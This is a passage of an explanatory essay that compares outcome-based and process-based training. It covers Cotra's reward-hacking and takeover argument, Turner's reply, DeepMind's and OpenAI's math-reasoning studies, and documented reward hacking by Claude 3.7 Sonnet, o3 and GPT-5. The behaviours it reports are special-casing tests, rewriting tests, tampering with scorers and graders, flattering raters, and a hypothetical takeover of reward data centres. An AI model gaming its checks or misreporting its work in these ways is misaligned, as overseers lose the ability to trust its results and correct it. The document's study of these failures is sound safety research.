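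Programming falls between the two. Unit tests are easy to run, but passing them doesn't prove that the code is correct, as the leap-year function shows. A formal proof would establish that the function is right for every year, but a developer who only runs tests doesn't require one.

Cotra also considered debate and amplification, two proposals for breaking a hard judgement into questions simple enough for people to reliably answer correctly. She knew of no working version. She knew of only one systematic study of debate, which used people in place of models and concluded that dishonest debaters often have a winning strategy. Even a method that worked might cost more than baseline HFDT, and this alignment tax would tempt companies to cut corners.

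Cotra considered whether training on more diverse tasks would make Alex more honest. In one experiment she described, an agent trained to collect a gem that was always yellow in a maze went for yellow objects instead of gems when both were present. Training with gems of many colours would probably have fixed this. Similarly, if raters had many different biases, these might cancel out, so that only honesty worked with every rater. Cotra conceded that uncertainty about the rater might often make Alex less manipulative. But Alex could pick up clues about who was rating it, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety could even make matters worse, because simple habits are less useful when every task is new, so Alex would get more practice at working out how to get the most reward from each one.

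Magma could deliberately give Alex chances to cheat, such as a flaw in the raters' website that would let Alex change its scores, and punish Alex for taking them. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on situations chosen to bring out its worst behaviour.

Continuing the invented example, suppose that 100 episodes still include two real openings worth 1 unit each, and Magma adds 18 traps that subtract 10 units each. A model that takes every opening gains 2 units and loses 180, so it averages −1.78 per episode. A model that never takes one averages 0, and a model that can tell the traps from the real openings still averages 0.02. The traps are therefore very effective against a model that can't tell the difference, but they also reward learning to tell it.

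Cotra accepted that traps would probably prevent some fraud and hacking, even in cases where Alex would have got away with it. But she worried about cases where Alex knows things Magma doesn't. If Alex finds a security flaw that it can recognize only because it understands computer hardware better than Magma's engineers do, it can be fairly sure that they did not plant the flaw as a trap.

Magma could go back and change the reward for bad behaviour it discovers later. Cotra expected this to teach Alex to avoid actions that people might later discover and punish, rather than bad actions in general. Alex would come to care about the reward on record after all the corrections. In the comments, Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credited with introducing her to many of the key arguments, pointed out that even a model that does only short tasks would then have a reason to care about the distant future,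 because someone might still change its past rewards.

All five replies assume that Alex is already trying to maximize reward and is clever enough to find any remaining ways to game it. A weaker model may game its reward less when there are fewer ways to do so. The replies therefore give much stronger reason to worry about very capable systems than to expect better raters and tests to fail on the models of the next few years.

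The *Appendices* also list measures that might help more, such as reading a model's motives from its internal workings, or having different models monitor one another. Cotra also suggested training raters to resist manipulation and having them reward a model "primarily or entirely" for following honest procedures, whatever the results. This is very close to process-based training, but Cotra wrote only a couple of sentences about it.

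### Breaking into the scoring system

Besides gaming its raters' judgement, Alex might find security holes in the computers that its reward passes through. The *Appendices* give several examples. Alex could edit the log of its actions before the raters see it, such as by correcting predictions that turned out wrong. It could produce text that looks like routine instructions for raters to enter a thumbs-up as an attention check. It could alter the website so that the thumbs-down button records a thumbs-up. It could also bribe a Magma employee with good ideas that would earn them a promotion.

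Cotra considered this more speculative than playing on people's biases. Such opportunities might be rare, and ordinary manipulation might be easier. People who discovered the behaviour would also find it alarming, and would probably impose a large penalty or retrain the model.

But Cotra argued that, whatever Alex's aims, if it tampers with its score even once as an experiment, the high reward immediately strengthens whatever led it to try. Chance and reinforcement are enough to start the behaviour, as with the leap-year shortcut. A later penalty might not fully undo the effect.

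The leap-year function, however, does not tamper with the scoring system. The tests run as designed, and the program passes them. Special-casing requires only that the tests be incomplete, so a model can do it without the access to the scoring system that tampering requires.

### From white lies to a takeover

Cotra worried about what Alex's habit of flattering its raters would turn into once Magma released the model. She did not think the habit was an imminent danger in itself, since students, advertisers and politicians do much the same.

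In the story, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. Science speeds up so much that people can no longer follow what the copies are doing, so people base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. At some point, the best way to get a high reward is to take over the data centre where the rewards are stored, or to force people to enter high ones. Cotra thought the outcome would be much the same if Alex had picked up other aims in training, because most aims are easier to pursue without human control. If Magma caught and punished an early takeover attempt, Alex would probably learn to wait for a better chance.

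Cotra made a conditional argument about takeover, not a dated forecast about coding models. She called her claim "narrow, but strong" and said she wasn't confident even of that. The story wasn't mainly what she expected, because she thought progress would probably be slower, with more specialized models and no clear line between training and release. The only probability she gave for the timing was a more than 5% chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive within ten years. In the comments, she put her probability of "doom from AI" at about 25%. This is consistent with her view that a takeover is more likely than not under the three assumptions, because she doubted that all of them would hold.

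### What would change her mind

Cotra wrote that she would change her mind mainly if someone found a flaw in her reasoning. She didn't expect much from experiments on 2022 models, which lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared such experiments, in an analogy she called "deliberately over-extreme", to aliens experimenting on mice to find out whether they should fear a human spaceship that will arrive in ten years.

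Still, the *Appendices* describe a kind of experiment that would move her a lot, if researchers succeeded at it many times in different areas:

1. Show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the colour red.
2. Choose a reward that seems to favour using the ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects, because training finds that more natural.
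4. Show that the prediction was right.

Cotra reasoned that anyone who expects a capable model not to play the training game claims to know a particular way training will fail to find the highest reward, and should therefore be able to predict such failures in simpler cases. She expected most people, including optimists, to think such results would be very hard to get.

A commenter called Shiroe found this part of *Without specific countermeasures* frustrating because it seemed to make the argument impossible to test by experiment. Cotra replied that most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk was empirical. She had meant only that it was hard to name a realistic experiment on existing models that would reassure her and that people who disagreed with her would accept as fair.

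Cotra also predicted that optimists and pessimists would read the same results differently. If researchers find bad behaviour, train it away and see it less and less often, an optimist will conclude that the training works, while a pessimist may suspect that the models have learned to recognize the tests. She wrote that this could go on for years. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since both visible gaming and its disappearance can fit.

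### Does a trained model want reward?

In the same month, Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputed the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Many readers had taken this idea from arguments like Cotra's. Turner, an alignment researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, called a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He did not expect training to produce such systems by default.

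Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot is tidying up, its internal computations are about trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later, the robot works out that the button causes the reward. It could press the button itself, but Turner questioned why it would, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leave the trash on the floor. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not be something the agent cares about.

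He also answered the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects models for high reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and approaching red things as strongly as seeking reward.

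Turner asked Cotra about this in the comments on *Without specific countermeasures*. She replied that her claim was "behavioral" and that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. She argued that many kinds of motive could lead a model to work out what earns the most reward and then do it, and that training would favour any of them over always doing the nice thing. Turner objected that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the right part of the brain produces reward, but they don't do this to themselves.

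In reply to Turner's essay, another researcher questioned whether people are a good guide, since much more than reinforcement learning goes on in a human brain. He also pointed out that in practice, reward doesn't always match doing the task. Turner's robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches the goal, but with human raters who make mistakes, or with three weak unit tests, a model that aims only to do the task will sometimes get less reward than one that aims at the score.

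Turner's account of learning fits the leap-year shortcut very well, since a model can learn the shortcut without wanting the reward or even knowing about it. Turner has since said that the essay was never about hard-coding the answers to tests. If he was right, models could still hard-code answers, but this would be much weaker evidence that they were aiming at reward and might one day seize it.

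The essay is weakest on language models. Turner admitted that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra had made this point in the *Appendices*, suggesting that Alex might adopt the goal of maximizing reward almost at once because it already understood the idea. Turner later accepted that this undercut one of his arguments, though he still did not expect ordinary training to produce reward optimizers.

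### Would training favour honesty?

Some researchers told Cotra that training might produce honest models even if dishonest ones earned slightly more. The *Appendices* answer three versions of this.

One objection is that honesty is simpler, because a liar has to keep track of both what is true and what it has told people. Cotra thought that a model might learn honesty for this reason if honesty earned almost as much reward as gaming, but she expected the gap to be large. The objection therefore depends on the size of the gap, which nobody had measured. Cotra later explained in the comments that she had meant the gap would be large under naive training. She thought that developers could narrow it, for instance by choosing questions that raters are sure about, or by asking different versions of the model the same question and checking that their answers agree.

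Another version is that a model might learn that clever tricks are bad while it is still too clumsy to get away with them, and keep the lesson. Most adults who learned as children not to steal don't keep looking for chances to steal. Cotra doubted that an early aversion would survive if deception kept earning significantly more reward. Ivan Vendrov, who had also commented on Ought's post, made a related argument. Training changes a model in small steps, so if its abilities grow gradually, it should be bad at deception before it is good at it, and people can punish the bad attempts. Another commenter said this could fail because a model that understands its own limits might expect to be caught and hold back from deceiving people until it was skilled enough.

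The last version of the objection is that training has often worked better than theory predicted. For example, very large networks handled new examples well when many people had expected them only to memorize old ones. Cotra answered that "better" in such cases meant closer to what earns a high reward. These cases therefore offer no reassurance about situations where earning a high reward differs from behaving well, which are the ones at issue.

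The dispute continued in March 2024, when Turner wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that developers could not plausibly end up with a schemer by scaling up networks, training them to predict text and adding a little training on human preferences. A schemer is a model that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Turner explicitly excluded training meant to make AI agentic and autonomous from this claim. A commenter asked about one such case, in which developers take models that reason at length and train them for an extremely long time on tasks that reward outcomes. That case is closer to Alex's training, and to what developers began to do later that year.

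### Could such training produce Alex at all?

A machine-learning researcher studying for a doctorate at Cambridge rejected the post's starting point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. They put the probability that baseline HFDT would lead to a system able to automate scientific research at "approximately 0". The commenter argued that such a system would have to come up with research ideas and judge whether they were good. For such work, people struggle to give accurate feedback, rewards are rare, and a single episode may be extremely long. Human feedback had worked in narrow settings with short episodes and frequent rewards. The commenter said most of the researchers they had asked, including some at DeepMind and Google Brain, also thought several pieces were missing.

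One person replied that a similar argument made five years earlier, when the network design behind modern language models was new, would have ruled out many things that language models could do by 2022. Another said that accurate feedback need not be a problem in mathematics, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

The point about mathematics proved more useful. DeepSeek's model learned to solve hard competition problems from a single score per answer, given after a long stretch of reasoning. Rare rewards were much less of an obstacle than the commenter had expected, at least where a program could check the result. Even if the objection had been right, it would have applied only to Alex the scientist, because writing a function that passes three tests takes far less ability.

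## What did DeepMind and OpenAI find when they compared the two kinds of training?

Ought, Karnofsky and Cotra had argued mostly from thought experiments. DeepMind published an experimental comparison of the two kinds of training in November 2022, and OpenAI published another in May 2023. Both used math problems that a language model solves in written steps, and both papers cite Ought and Cotra. DeepMind found that feedback on answers and feedback on steps led to about the same number of right answers, though models given feedback on answers sometimes reached more of them through bad reasoning. OpenAI found that feedback on steps led to more right answers than feedback on answers did.

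### Ninety-six attempts at every problem

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. All the answers are whole numbers, so a program can check them. The researchers started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, trained on 7,118 problems, and tested on 1,319.

They prepared this model in one of two ways. In the "few-shot" version, the model saw five solved problems in its prompt and no other human reasoning. In the other, they first trained it to imitate the step-by-step solutions people wrote for GSM8K. They counted this as process-based because the model learns from every step of a good solution, not only the answer.

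Reinforcement learning came next, in a simple form called expert iteration. The model writes many attempts, a filter picks out good ones, and the model trains to imitate those. DeepMind ran five rounds of this and compared three filters:

- In final-answer training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the filter kept solutions with the right answer.
- In training against the outcome-supervised reward model, the filter kept whichever of the 96 solutions the reward model scored highest.
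- In training against the process-supervised reward model, the model wrote 96 versions of the next step. The reward model chose the best one, and the model carried on from there.

Both reward models gave a score after each step. For the outcome-supervised model, every step in a solution was labeled "correct" if the solution ended in the right answer. For the process-supervised model, annotators looked for the first major mistake, defined as a step that contains wrong information or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the qualifying test. They supplied usable labels for 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, a total of 9,856 steps.

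That is a small dataset for training a reward model, so DeepMind started the process-supervised model from a copy of the outcome-supervised one. The process-supervised model was therefore trained with both kinds of supervision, which makes the comparison less clean.

At test time, each trained model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. DeepMind then chose an answer by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

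### Two mistakes that cancel out

In one GSM8K problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week but sells only 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. The task is to find how many crates short of the target Sam is. The sales add up to 65, so the answer is 55.

A few-shot model that DeepMind had trained on final answers got this right, but for the wrong reasons. Here is its solution in outline, with the labels that each kind of reward model would learn from:

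| Step | Label from the final answer | Label from the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start with 120 and subtract 20, 15, 12 and 18 | Correct | Correct |
| 2. 120 − 55 = 65 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 3. Sam sold 65 crates, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55 | Correct | Incorrect |
| 4. Final answer: 55 | Correct | Incorrect |

In step 2 the model added up the sales wrongly and got 55 instead of 65. This left 65 crates, which should have been the number Sam failed to sell. In step 3 the model treated it as the number he did sell, and the second mistake cancelled the first. (Step 3 happens to be true when read by itself. It still counts as incorrect because it comes after the first mistake.)

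Final-answer training can put this solution straight into the next round, where the model learns to imitate all of it, including step 2. Training against the process-supervised reward model would probably reject it because of step 2, since any of the 96 candidates that added the sales correctly should score higher. It is harder to predict how the outcome-supervised reward model would score it. That model's training labels would mark all four steps as correct, but it scores new solutions from their text alone, without the labels.

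### Similar answers, different reasoning

To measure trace error, DeepMind had two people check 200 right-answer solutions from each model for wrong steps. These are the main results:

| Training | How DeepMind chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then final-answer training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation only | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
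| Few-shot, then final-answer training | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, then final-answer training | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Few-shot, then training against the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
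| Imitation, then training against the process-supervised reward model | Process-supervised reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because neither involves a reward model. Final-answer training got almost as many problems right as imitation did, and people had to write far less for it. An answer is one to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while a written solution is hundreds of tokens long. But the model trained on answers had a noticeably higher trace error. One of its solutions used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks.

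Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. They wrote that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best, but that figure applies only to models that started from five examples. The model in the fourth row of the table was also trained on final answers, and its trace error was only 3.7%. It had first imitated human solutions, and an outcome-supervised reward model chose among its attempts.

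The starting point seems to have mattered at least as much as the reward. With the same reward model choosing the solutions, final-answer training left less than a third as much trace error when it started from a model trained by imitation as when it started from a few-shot model. The two procedures also differed in other small ways, but the pattern makes sense because a model that already reasons properly will mostly give the filter sound solutions to keep.

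The ranges are a reason for more caution. The bottom of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake in it, while the top requires only one rater to find a mistake. When both raters had to find a mistake, the few-shot model trained on final answers had a trace error of 2.1%, and the one trained against the outcome-supervised reward model had 2.6%. The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% therefore comes entirely from solutions on which the raters disagreed.

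Raters disagreed a lot. They gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Mistakes are subtler in solutions with right answers than in those with wrong answers, which usually contain a clear mistake. DeepMind printed five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as faulty, including Sam's, and thought that one of them, where the rater had objected to a blank line, was actually fine.

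Even so, bad reasoning appears to have made wrong answers harder to filter out. DeepMind let the models decline to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. This cut the error rate on the remaining questions about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions, in one case from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only threefold for the few-shot model trained on final answers. A possible reason is that a reward model can use the steps to estimate whether an answer is correct, but only if the steps are sound.

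### How a reward model learned to check steps from answers alone

Training against the outcome-supervised reward model worked surprisingly well, given that this reward model was never trained on human judgements of individual steps. In the few-shot version it learned only from answers, yet the model trained against it had a trace error of 5.5%.

DeepMind found an explanation in the reward model's predictions, which matched the labels it had learned from 77% of the time but matched the annotators' labels for single steps 85% of the time. The reward model had learned to predict something closer to whether the steps so far were correct than to whether the answer would be right.

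Uesato and colleagues suspected that checking the steps was easier to learn than computing the answer. To predict whether a solution to Sam's problem will end in the right answer, a reward model could compute the answer, 55, and compare, or it could detect that 20, 15, 12 and 18 don't add up to 55. In grade-school arithmetic a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so a reward model that learns to detect wrong steps will predict its labels well. It will also give a low score to the rare solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step.

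Training against the reward model was also a stricter filter, because it kept only the highest-scoring of the 96 solutions, whereas few-shot final-answer training kept every solution that reached 55, sound or not. Sam's faulty solution would have had to outscore every sound one to be kept. The stricter filter also reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 13.8%.

DeepMind warned that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. Faulty code can pass weak tests much more easily. If most programs that passed the three leap-year tests did so by special-casing, a reward model trained on the test results might well learn to reward special-casing.

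### When is a right answer enough?

As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests outcome-based feedback for tasks with "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" and process-based feedback for the rest. Uesato and colleagues explain that if a program can check the final answer, or the user can check it quickly, the error rate on final answers is a fairly complete measure of performance. They contrast this with answering factual questions, where a correct answer is of little use if the reader can't see what supports it.

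The advice depends on what "complete" means. A GSM8K answer key is complete as far as the answer goes, because only one number is right. The three leap-year tests are reliable, because they give the same correct verdict on every run, but they are badly incomplete, because many wrong programs pass them. Read strictly, the advice was sound and would have counted against training on weak tests. But a hurried developer could easily read it as approving any task a program can check, and coding with unit tests looks like an ideal example.

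The paper also repeated two arguments from earlier that year, though DeepMind's experiments tested neither. Like Karnofsky, DeepMind argued that rating each action by itself removes the incentive to tamper with results. It also doubted, as Cotra had, that penalties would stop tampering that developers can't detect.

Uesato and colleagues wrote that their dataset was too narrow to study certain safety problems, and that they expected process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a math problem usually lowers a model's chances of reaching the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may raise the user's rating.

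Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, later put this point into a formula. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's solutions use sound reasoning. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta$. If the reward depends only on the answer, then under the scoring formula that DeepSeek used, the average $A$ in a large group of attempts is

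$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for sound solutions and } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for unsound ones,}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training on answers makes sound reasoning more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

In an invented example, half the solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. Sound solutions then get an average $A$ of 0.8, and unsound ones get −0.8. On a hard programming problem with weak tests, honest attempts might instead pass 10% of the time and special-cased ones 90%. The same formula then gives honest attempts −0.8 and special-cased ones 0.8. Training on outcomes therefore favours good work only where good work is more likely to score well, as it is for Sam's bread but may not be for code.

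DeepMind used grade-school math problems, where right answers are much less likely to come with faulty reasoning than in harder mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level expertise checked solutions from 12 open models. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on the grade-school set GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH collection, and 51.8% on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

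Training on answers does not necessarily shrink that share. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics, rewarding only the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning, as judged by another model, stayed at about 30%. This is compatible with the formula. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still rest on flawed reasoning, sound solutions rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts, and correct answers with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%.

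In some of the solutions, it is unclear whether the written steps had anything to do with the answer. In another of DeepMind's examples, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that its owner rows, and she rows 80 feet. The model concluded in its reasoning that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, but on the next line it gave the final answer as 16, which is right. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the model.

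Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how much the answer changed. After training on answers alone, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning. Training the model a little to imitate good solutions before the reinforcement learning largely fixed both problems, which fits the advantage that imitation gave DeepMind's models.

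### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

OpenAI's study was much larger. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 before it had any training on human preferences, and took its problems from MATH, a set of competition questions much harder than the problems DeepMind used. The study's dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels for single steps, roughly 80 times as many as DeepMind had. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

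People marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and the process-supervised reward model learned to predict the marks. To score a whole solution, OpenAI multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step could greatly lower the score. A ten-step solution whose steps are each 99% likely to be correct scores about 0.90, but if one of those steps drops to 20%, the score falls to about 0.18.

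A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so OpenAI mostly had people label solutions that had a wrong final answer but that its best reward model so far had rated highly. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions had the right answer. The dataset is mainly about finding where a wrong solution went wrong, and it has comparatively few cases like Sam's.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, each reward model picked its favourite, and a program checked the answer. Lightman and colleagues reported these results:

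| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process-supervised reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process-supervised reward model's lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. It also did best on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which GPT-4 could not have seen during training. It solved 72.9% of those problems, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

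The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels. OpenAI therefore ran a second experiment, in which it trained much smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. To avoid the cost of human labelling, it used its best process-supervised reward model to produce the labels. The first kind marked each step up to the first mistake. The second marked the whole solution as correct only if every step was correct, and the third marked it as correct if the final answer was correct.

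Reward models trained on labels for each step did best at every dataset size. Those trained on labels for whole solutions did noticeably better when the labels depended on all the steps than when they depended only on the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attributed this difference to solutions like Sam's, which reach the right answer through bad reasoning and so pass an answer check. Accepting such solutions therefore made a reward model worse even at finding right answers.

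The experiment also helps explain why DeepMind had found the two methods about equal. A small amount of feedback on steps performed about as well as a large amount of feedback on answers, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. Feedback on steps performed better only when there was a lot of it.

### A negative alignment tax?

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Citing Cotra and DeepMind's paper, they also warned that in the worst case, models trained on outcomes could learn to exploit the reward and become misaligned. Because process supervision had also performed better, they said it had a "negative alignment tax" and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the accompanying announcement, limited the claim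 to "at least in the math domain" and added that nobody knew how far the result would generalize.

The claim is true of accuracy in this experiment, but developers also care about cost when deciding how to train a model, and there the tax was clearly positive. A program can check the answers in MATH for almost nothing, while OpenAI paid people for more than a million labels, including some it later discarded as unusable.

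A more important limit is that OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues stated this explicitly, describing it as a natural next step that they left for later. They trained the writing model only to lay out its solutions in a standard format, and applied process supervision to the reward model, which then ranked finished solutions. The announcement opened by saying that OpenAI had trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding each correct step, which makes it sound as though the writing model received those rewards.

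Sorting puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions can make any kind of solution at most 1,860 times as common. If one in ten million of a model's solutions uses a trick that fools the reward model, sorting will select that trick in at most about one problem in 5,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round starts from a model that the previous round changed, so a trick that works can go from very rare to common.

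OpenAI's result therefore shows that a process-supervised reward model is better at picking right answers from a fixed set of candidates. It doesn't show that training a model against that reward model would give better or safer results than training directly on answers, which is the comparison that mattered once developers took up large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepMind had made a similar comparison, with only five rounds of training, between two models that had both started from imitation. The one trained against a process-supervised reward model gave slightly fewer wrong answers, 12.9% against 14.2%. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) found a larger advantage on GSM8K with a very small model, although the more accurate version's reasoning was less often sound in a sample of 45 questions.

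### Could either study have caught a model gaming its reward?

Neither study was designed to test whether outcome-based training leads models to game their rewards. DeepMind measured how often solutions with the right answer contained faulty reasoning. OpenAI judged its reward models only by the final answers of the solutions they picked, so it did not directly measure even how often the reasoning was faulty.

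Faulty reasoning and gaming are easy to run together, since in both cases a model earns a reward it doesn't fully deserve. But when the model wrote that Sam missed his target by 55 crates, he had missed it by 55 crates. Someone who needed only the number would have lost nothing. Someone who runs the leap-year function on 2024 gets a wrong result. For a model to special-case, the grader has to accept wrong results, and an answer key with one whole number per problem hardly ever does. (A solution with wrong steps and a right answer has more in common with overclaiming, because it misinforms the reader about how sound the work was.)

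The learned reward models, however, could give a persuasive wrong solution a high score. DeepMind trained against its reward models for five rounds and saw fewer wrong answers, so the training did not lead to serious exploitation. OpenAI did find a trace of it. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised reward model did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that scored higher than all the right ones. Lightman and colleagues called these wrong solutions "adversarial examples", though the solutions were not written to fool the reward model.

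The process-supervised reward model performed well on the same problems, which is modest evidence that feedback on steps makes a grader harder to fool, but it could still accept a wrong step. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random one back, and GPT-4 had to find the probability that both bags end up with their original contents. GPT-4 counted five ways for this to happen when there are ten, and the reward model accepted the step. GPT-4 had not been trained to get past the reward model, and OpenAI did not test how many more such mistakes that training would have produced.

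## How closely did the warnings describe models that special-case tests?

DeepMind and OpenAI ran their comparisons on math problems with a single right answer, where a model can hardly earn a reward for a wrong result. Incorrect code can pass its tests much more easily. Several of the warnings from 2022 and 2023 explain why training on such tests would go wrong, but none gives an example of a model writing code just to pass them. The closest descriptions come from people who studied automatic bug fixing and weren't making predictions about language models.

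### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

In February 2025 Anthropic described test special-casing in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model worked as a coding agent, writing programs and running the tests itself, it occasionally returned the expected test values directly, much as `return year == 2000` does. Sometimes it rewrote the tests to match its code's output.

The model rarely special-cased tests from the start. Typically it tried several general solutions, ran the tests and debugged the failures, and added special cases only after failing repeatedly. It did so particularly when the tests contradicted each other or when a general solution couldn't cover some awkward case. The model often labelled the shortcut in a comment, such as "# special case for test XYZ".

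Anthropic attributed the special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The link between special-casing and repeated failure fits that explanation, because under a scoring formula like DeepSeek's, a shortcut gets the largest boost on tasks where honest attempts almost never pass.

People who tried the model before its release didn't notice the problem, because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. Anthropic made changes that significantly reduced it before launch, but called them partial. The system card is good evidence that the behaviour occurred and of what Anthropic thought caused it, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

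METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported more elaborate cases four months later. METR, which tests how well AI models do long technical tasks by themselves, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program timed the result and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer and returned that. It also switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. In a third, it replaced the grading function with one that always reported success.

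In all three cases, o3 tampered with the scoring system, which is different from special-casing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both, since editing a test file is also tampering.

METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suspected that the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The true rates may be higher, because METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

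Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped on one task that METR ran 20 times with each prompt. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which reprints METR's figures, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The difference between 80% and 95% means little with so few runs. METR had also given these tasks to people, who earned more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

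### Tests that only a cheat can pass

METR had to look for cheating and then decide whether each case counted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by giving models tests they could pass only by cheating.

Suppose someone adds a test to the leap-year task that requires the function to return `False` for 2024. The task description still gives the real rule, so a correct function now fails. A program passes only if it contains something like `if year == 2024: return False`, which shows that the model put passing the tests ahead of following the task description.

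The researchers altered two existing collections in this way. LiveCodeBench consists of short competition problems, and SWE-bench consists of bugs from real software projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of each, they changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they copied a test and gave the copy a different expected answer. They told the models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to change the tests.

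OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones by cheating, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Models differed in how they cheated. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while Anthropic's models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. The conflicting tasks required more ingenuity, because an ordinary function can't return both true and false for 2024. Some models wrote code that counted how many times the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Others returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

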